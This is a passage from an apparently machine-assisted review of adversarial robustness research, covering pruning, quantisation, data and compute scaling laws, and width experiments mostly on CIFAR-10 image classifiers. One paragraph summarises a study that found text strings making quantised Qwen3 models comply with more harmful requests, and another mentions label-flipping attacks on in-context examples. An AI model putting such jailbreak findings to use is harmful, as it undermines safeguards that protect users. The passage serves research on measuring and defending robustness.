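Neither 50% pruning nor 8-bit rounding changed accuracy much. At 70% pruning, clean accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy under PGD was already below 25%, so a collapse to guessing could not lower it. Attacks made for the full-precision network worked almost as well on the 8-bit versions as direct attacks, so there was no sign of the failure that Gupta and Ajanthan found. They transferred less well to the 50% pruned network, whose gradients differed more in direction from the original's. Testing a pruned network with attacks made for the original can therefore overstate its robustness.

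*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) measured the robustness of 12 code-writing language models before and after quantisation, attacking them with changes to characters, words and sentences. The quantised model was more robust in 51.6% of comparisons and the original in 42.9%. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found strings of text that made quantised Qwen3 models comply with more harmful requests but didn't work on the original models. This shows that robustness may not carry over to the quantised version, but not which version is weaker overall, because the study didn't look for strings that work only on the originals.

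### Comparing networks by bits

The adversarially trained image classifiers can be ordered by size in bits. In this table, the sizes of pruned networks include the bits needed to record which weights remain. The size for filter pruning is calculated assuming that every layer loses half its filters.

| Study | Compression | Ratio by parameter count | Ratio by bits | Robust accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
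| Sehwag and colleagues | VGG16, half the filters | about 4 | about 4 | 0.73 |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-20, 4 bits, random start | 1 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | VGG16, 90% of single weights | 10 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | VGG16, 95% of single weights | 20 | 17 | 0.94 |
| Gupta and Ajanthan | ResNet18, binary weights | 1 | 32 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | VGG16, 99% of single weights | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |

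Apart from the filter result, robustness falls steadily as the compression ratio measured in bits rises, but it shows no clear pattern with parameter count. This suggests that bits matter more than parameter count, though the networks and attacks differ too much for a firm conclusion. The filter result suggests that width or concentrated sensitivity matters, though poor retraining may have contributed. The difference between adversarial training and distillation at 4 bits suggests that the training method matters, and this is the only comparison here that reverses whether standard or robust accuracy falls first.

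The missing experiment would compress copies of one adversarially trained network to the same number of bits, each by a different method: removing single weights, removing filters, factorising layers or rounding weights. Every version would need the same adversarial retraining, several repeated runs and testing with an attack that corrects for hidden gradients. Reporting the layer norms alongside clean and robust accuracy would help to separate the effects of concentration and width, especially if some of the filter-pruned networks were trained with a penalty that kept their remaining filters similar in size.

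## Whether size, data or computing power limits robustness

Researchers usually train large networks with more images and computing power than small ones, so gains that seem to come from size may come from the extra data or computing power. If data rather than capacity limits a network's robustness, shrinking the network should do little harm until it can no longer fit its training data.

### More data for a model of the same size

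In a simple model of two classes, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning. The typical image of one class is a list $\theta$ of $d$ pixel values, each about 1 in size, and the typical image of the other class is $-\theta$. An example with label $y$, which is 1 or −1, is

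$$x = y\theta + \sigma g$$

Here $g$ is Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel, and $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$. For CIFAR-10, $d^{1/4}$ is about 7.4, so the noise is much larger than the signal in any one pixel. A classifier can still work because the signal adds up over thousands of pixels while the noise partly cancels.

One way to train a linear classifier is to multiply each training example by its label and use the average of the results as the weights. With $n$ examples, each weight is its correct value plus noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A clean test image scores about $d$ on the correct side, and if the constant in $\sigma$ is small enough, a single training example is sufficient for an error of at most 1%.

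An attacker who can move every pixel by $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. While noise dominates the weights, that is about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping it below $d$ requires

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \;\approx\; \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants, this many examples are enough for $\epsilon$ up to 1/4. They also proved that no learning method can work with many fewer, because with less than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the expected robust accuracy is barely above the 50% that comes from giving every image the same label. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the extra data needed therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

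The robust classifier needs more data than the ordinary one but no more capacity, since both have $d$ weights. A larger network can't make up for too few examples, because the lower limit on the number of examples applies to every kind of model.

The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every pixel is 1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each pixel back to 1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for robustness too. The rounding step adds no weights. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding such a step to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness.

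*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) derives separate thresholds for clean error and sensitivity to attack in a linear model that predicts a number instead of a class. Each input has one informative coordinate and $d$ uninformative ones, and the informative coordinate has $\gamma$ times the variance of each uninformative one. The predictor is a weighted sum of the $n$ training examples, so it also picks up some of their uninformative parts. If it gives the informative coordinate its correct weight, these parts have a combined length of at least $\sqrt{d}/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$.

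A random test input rarely points along the leftover, which adds only its squared length, $d/(\gamma^2 n)$, to the average error. An attacker can point the whole perturbation along it. A perturbation with a typical size of $\delta$ per coordinate has length $\delta\sqrt{d}$ and changes the prediction by $\delta d/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$. The number of examples needed is therefore of order

$$n_{\text{clean}} \approx \frac{d}{\gamma^2}, \qquad n_{\text{adv}} \approx \frac{\delta^2 d^2}{\gamma^2\tau^2}$$

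where $\tau$ is the largest change in the prediction that one is willing to accept.

When $d = 50{,}000$ and $\gamma = 100$, training on 100 examples gives an average squared error of 0.05, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. But a perturbation of 0.1 per coordinate can change the prediction by 5, while a typical label has a magnitude of about 1. Reducing that change to 0.5 takes 10,000 examples. The predictor has 50,001 weights in both cases. This is linear regression with idealised training inputs, so the 100-fold increase in examples can't be carried over to image classifiers.

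Sometimes neither more data nor more capacity would improve robustness. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, considered images whose pixel values are uniformly random between 0 and 1. If the correct label depends on whether the first pixel is above one half, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can flip about 6% of a perfect classifier's answers. If it depends on whether the average pixel is above one half, the attacker can flip at least 91% for images the size of CIFAR-10's. Both classifiers have a single flat boundary. In the second task the attack changes the correct label, so no network with perfect clean accuracy could resist it.

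Small changes to real images can also greatly affect robustness. Ding and colleagues trained networks for provable robustness on MNIST and on a version with every pixel rounded to black or white. The verified error was 37.70% on the original images and 3.00% on the rounded ones, which look almost identical. They also examined whether more capacity or data would remove such differences but reached no definite answer.

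### Fitting the training images and labelling new ones

On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network until it correctly labelled almost all its attacked training images. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. The network therefore had enough capacity to fit its training set, but much of its robustness didn't carry over to new images. The narrow network of Mądry and colleagues failed to fit even its attacked training images. The wide network would probably have gained most from more data, and the narrow one from more capacity or better training.

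Schmidt and colleagues also varied the number of training images. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. This is direct evidence that, on at least one real dataset, robustness needs more data than clean accuracy does.

Longer training can widen the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. Robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines, which researchers call robust overfitting. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* traces the decline mainly to predictions becoming easier to change, rather than to mistakes on clean images.

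In the same paper's AutoAttack results, extra unlabelled training images raised robust accuracy more than extra weights did. A WRN-34-10 trained without the extra images had 54.73% robust accuracy. A slightly smaller WRN-28-10 trained with them had 60.02%, about 5 points more. Doubling the width of the second network added less than 2 points, bringing it to 61.84%.

A wide network may have more capacity than it can use well with 50,000 training images, which may partly explain why moderate pruning often does so little harm. At extreme pruning ratios, the network may no longer fit the attacked training images, in which case extra data would help less.

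### Returns from computing power

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million weights. They varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the activation function and the length of training, and added a million synthetic images to some runs. They then sorted the runs into 19 groups by the amount of computation, took the best AutoAttack result in each group, and fitted

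$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{computation})^{\alpha}$$

The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.01. Doubling the computation therefore multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.007, which would add 0.4 points to a network with 60% robust accuracy. Ten times the computation would add 1.4 points. Debenedetti and colleagues contrast this with much faster gains in standard training, but they take those results from earlier work and trained no standard networks themselves.

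Their results also suggest that the effects of network size and data on robustness depend on each other. Without synthetic images, robust accuracy varied a lot with the loss function and with whether training averaged the weights over time. With synthetic images, these choices mattered less and network size mattered more, as one would expect if the larger networks had been short of data.

A year later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data systematically. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Each network saw nearly every image only once, so more training always meant new data. For perfect synthetic images, the fitted loss has the form

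$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. With poorer images, $B$ and $E$ take different values. Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero for a perfect match. In one version of the fit, the remaining loss $E$ was 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images from one of the best generators, at a distance of 1.76. Neither size nor quantity can remove that difference.

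The fit also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size $N$ and data $D$. With good images, the best $N$ and $D$ both grow roughly as the square root of the computation, so neither is the main bottleneck. With the poorest images, the best $N$ grew as the 0.73 power of the computation and the best $D$ as only the 0.27 power, so a researcher with poor synthetic images would do better to use extra computation mostly for a larger network. However, the fitted loss combines clean and robust performance, so it can't show which gains more from size.

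### The ceiling and the best results

If the trend continues, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. To find out why, three of the researchers tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%.

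Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Part of the apparent shortfall in robustness therefore comes from the benchmark's perturbation limit, and more capacity would not remove that part.

The close match between the two 90% figures is less convincing than it looks. The study had only three human participants, and the fitted curve reaches human performance only at about $10^{30}$ operations, around a hundred million times the computation used in all the experiments combined.

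A smaller network can be more robust than a larger one trained with the same amount of computation. The previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights, had 70.69% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that it was too large for its training budget. With the same computation, they trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights on more data and reached 71.59%.

A WRN-94-16 trained with a bigger budget and 500 million samples set the 2024 record of 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28%, only 1.6 points more, with almost the same clean accuracy.

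*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a much stronger benefit from size in pretrained image models. In its fitted formula, every tenfold increase in the number of weights lowers the average success rate of attacks by 13.4 percentage points. But the average covers random perturbations, masks that hide parts of the picture, and corrupted or restyled photographs. None of these tests uses gradients to search for the worst change to an image, so the result is weak evidence about robustness to PGD or AutoAttack.

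### Replacing weights with data

Within limits, more training data can make up for a smaller network. In Bartoldson and colleagues' fit, a network half the best size reaches the same loss with about 10% more computation. Computation is proportional to the number of weights times the number of images, so the smaller network needs about 2.2 times as many images. An engineer who needs a small robust network may therefore be able to train one for longer on good synthetic images instead of pruning a large one. But the smallest network in the fit has 6 million weights, compared with 153,000 in HYDRA's VGG16 at 99% pruning, and extra data may stop making up for size long before a network is that small.

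The exchange can also work in the other direction, at least in a synthetic setting. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) studied in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They used a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems and an adversary that could shift the tasks by a distance $\rho$ from the expected ones.

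In the experiments, the number of extra examples needed to keep the error at its target grew roughly as $a\rho^2$. As capacity, measured by attention head size, rose from 16 to 256, the coefficient $a$ fell steadily from about 1,195 to 675. The largest model still needed more than half as many extra examples as the smallest.

This fall is an experimental result, not part of the paper's theorem. It is also only an analogy for image classifiers, because the adversary changes the task instead of perturbing an input. Size predicted robustness less reliably in tests on real language models, where the attack flipped the labels of some examples in the prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly more flipped labels than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

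### Gains from each doubling of size

If robustness needs capacity more than clean accuracy does, adding weights while holding the data fixed should improve robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* allows a rough check, with results for 34-layer wide residual networks of three widths, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images and attacked with 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255.

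The training loss is the loss on clean images plus $\lambda$ times a penalty for the harm an attack does. In adversarial training the penalty is the increase in loss under attack, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the standard form. TRADES, a widely used variant, instead penalises the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. Rows marked "best" use the $\lambda$ that gave the highest robust accuracy at each width.

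| Training | $\lambda$ | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 77.30% / 47.99% | 85.82% / 50.87% | 85.62% / 50.12% |
| Adversarial | best | 74.04% / 49.24% | 83.95% / 54.36% | 85.41% / 55.78% |
| TRADES | 6 | 76.26% / 47.81% | 84.44% / 54.45% | 84.90% / 54.18% |
| TRADES | best | 73.78% / 48.01% | 81.59% / 55.61% | 82.21% / 56.43% |

Going from width 1 to width 5 multiplies the number of weights by about 25, which is 4.6 doublings. With standard adversarial training, each doubling adds about 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy. With the best $\lambda$ at each width, the gains are 2.1 and 1.1 points. With TRADES and the best $\lambda$, they are nearly equal, at 1.7 and 1.6 points.

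Over this range, clean accuracy gains at least as many points as robust accuracy in every row, though with TRADES robust accuracy gains a larger share of its starting value. Between widths 5 and 10 the gains are much smaller, and robust accuracy gains more than clean accuracy only for TRADES with the best $\lambda$ (0.8 points against 0.6).

How much size appears to help depends heavily on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, going from width 1 to width 10 adds 2.1 points of robust accuracy, the same gain that Mądry and colleagues found. Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each width raises the gain to 6.5 points. Wider networks need a larger $\lambda$, so an experiment that changes the size but keeps $\lambda$ fixed also changes how well the training suits the network. The same could happen when researchers prune a network and retrain it with the original loss.

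As the TRADES networks with $\lambda = 6$ widen, the share of images whose predicted label doesn't change under attack falls from 69.3% to 68.3% and then 67.3%. The paper takes this as evidence that wider networks give less stable predictions, but the share includes wrong answers that stay the same. At width 1, about nine in ten of the mislabelled images count as stable, so a network can look more stable by making more mistakes. Among correctly labelled images, the share that stays correct rises from 62.7% at width 1 to 64.5% at width 5, then slips to 63.8% at width 10. With standard adversarial training, however, the same share falls from 62.1% to 59.3% and then 58.5%, which fits the paper's argument better.

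The paper also proves an upper limit on how steeply the loss can change near an image, and this limit grows as the square root of the network's width. The theorem applies to idealised networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness sets a lower limit on steepness, which falls as networks grow. The two results are consistent, because a wide network can be smoother than a narrow one but training won't necessarily make it so.

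These slopes are approximate. The networks all trained for the same number of passes over the data, so the wider ones also used more computing power, and three widths are too few to show the shape of the curve. The balance may also shift in very large networks, where clean accuracy has little room to rise. Between the 79-million-weight network of Bartoldson and colleagues and their record holder, clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points and robust accuracy by 2.1, but the record holder had both more weights and a larger training budget.
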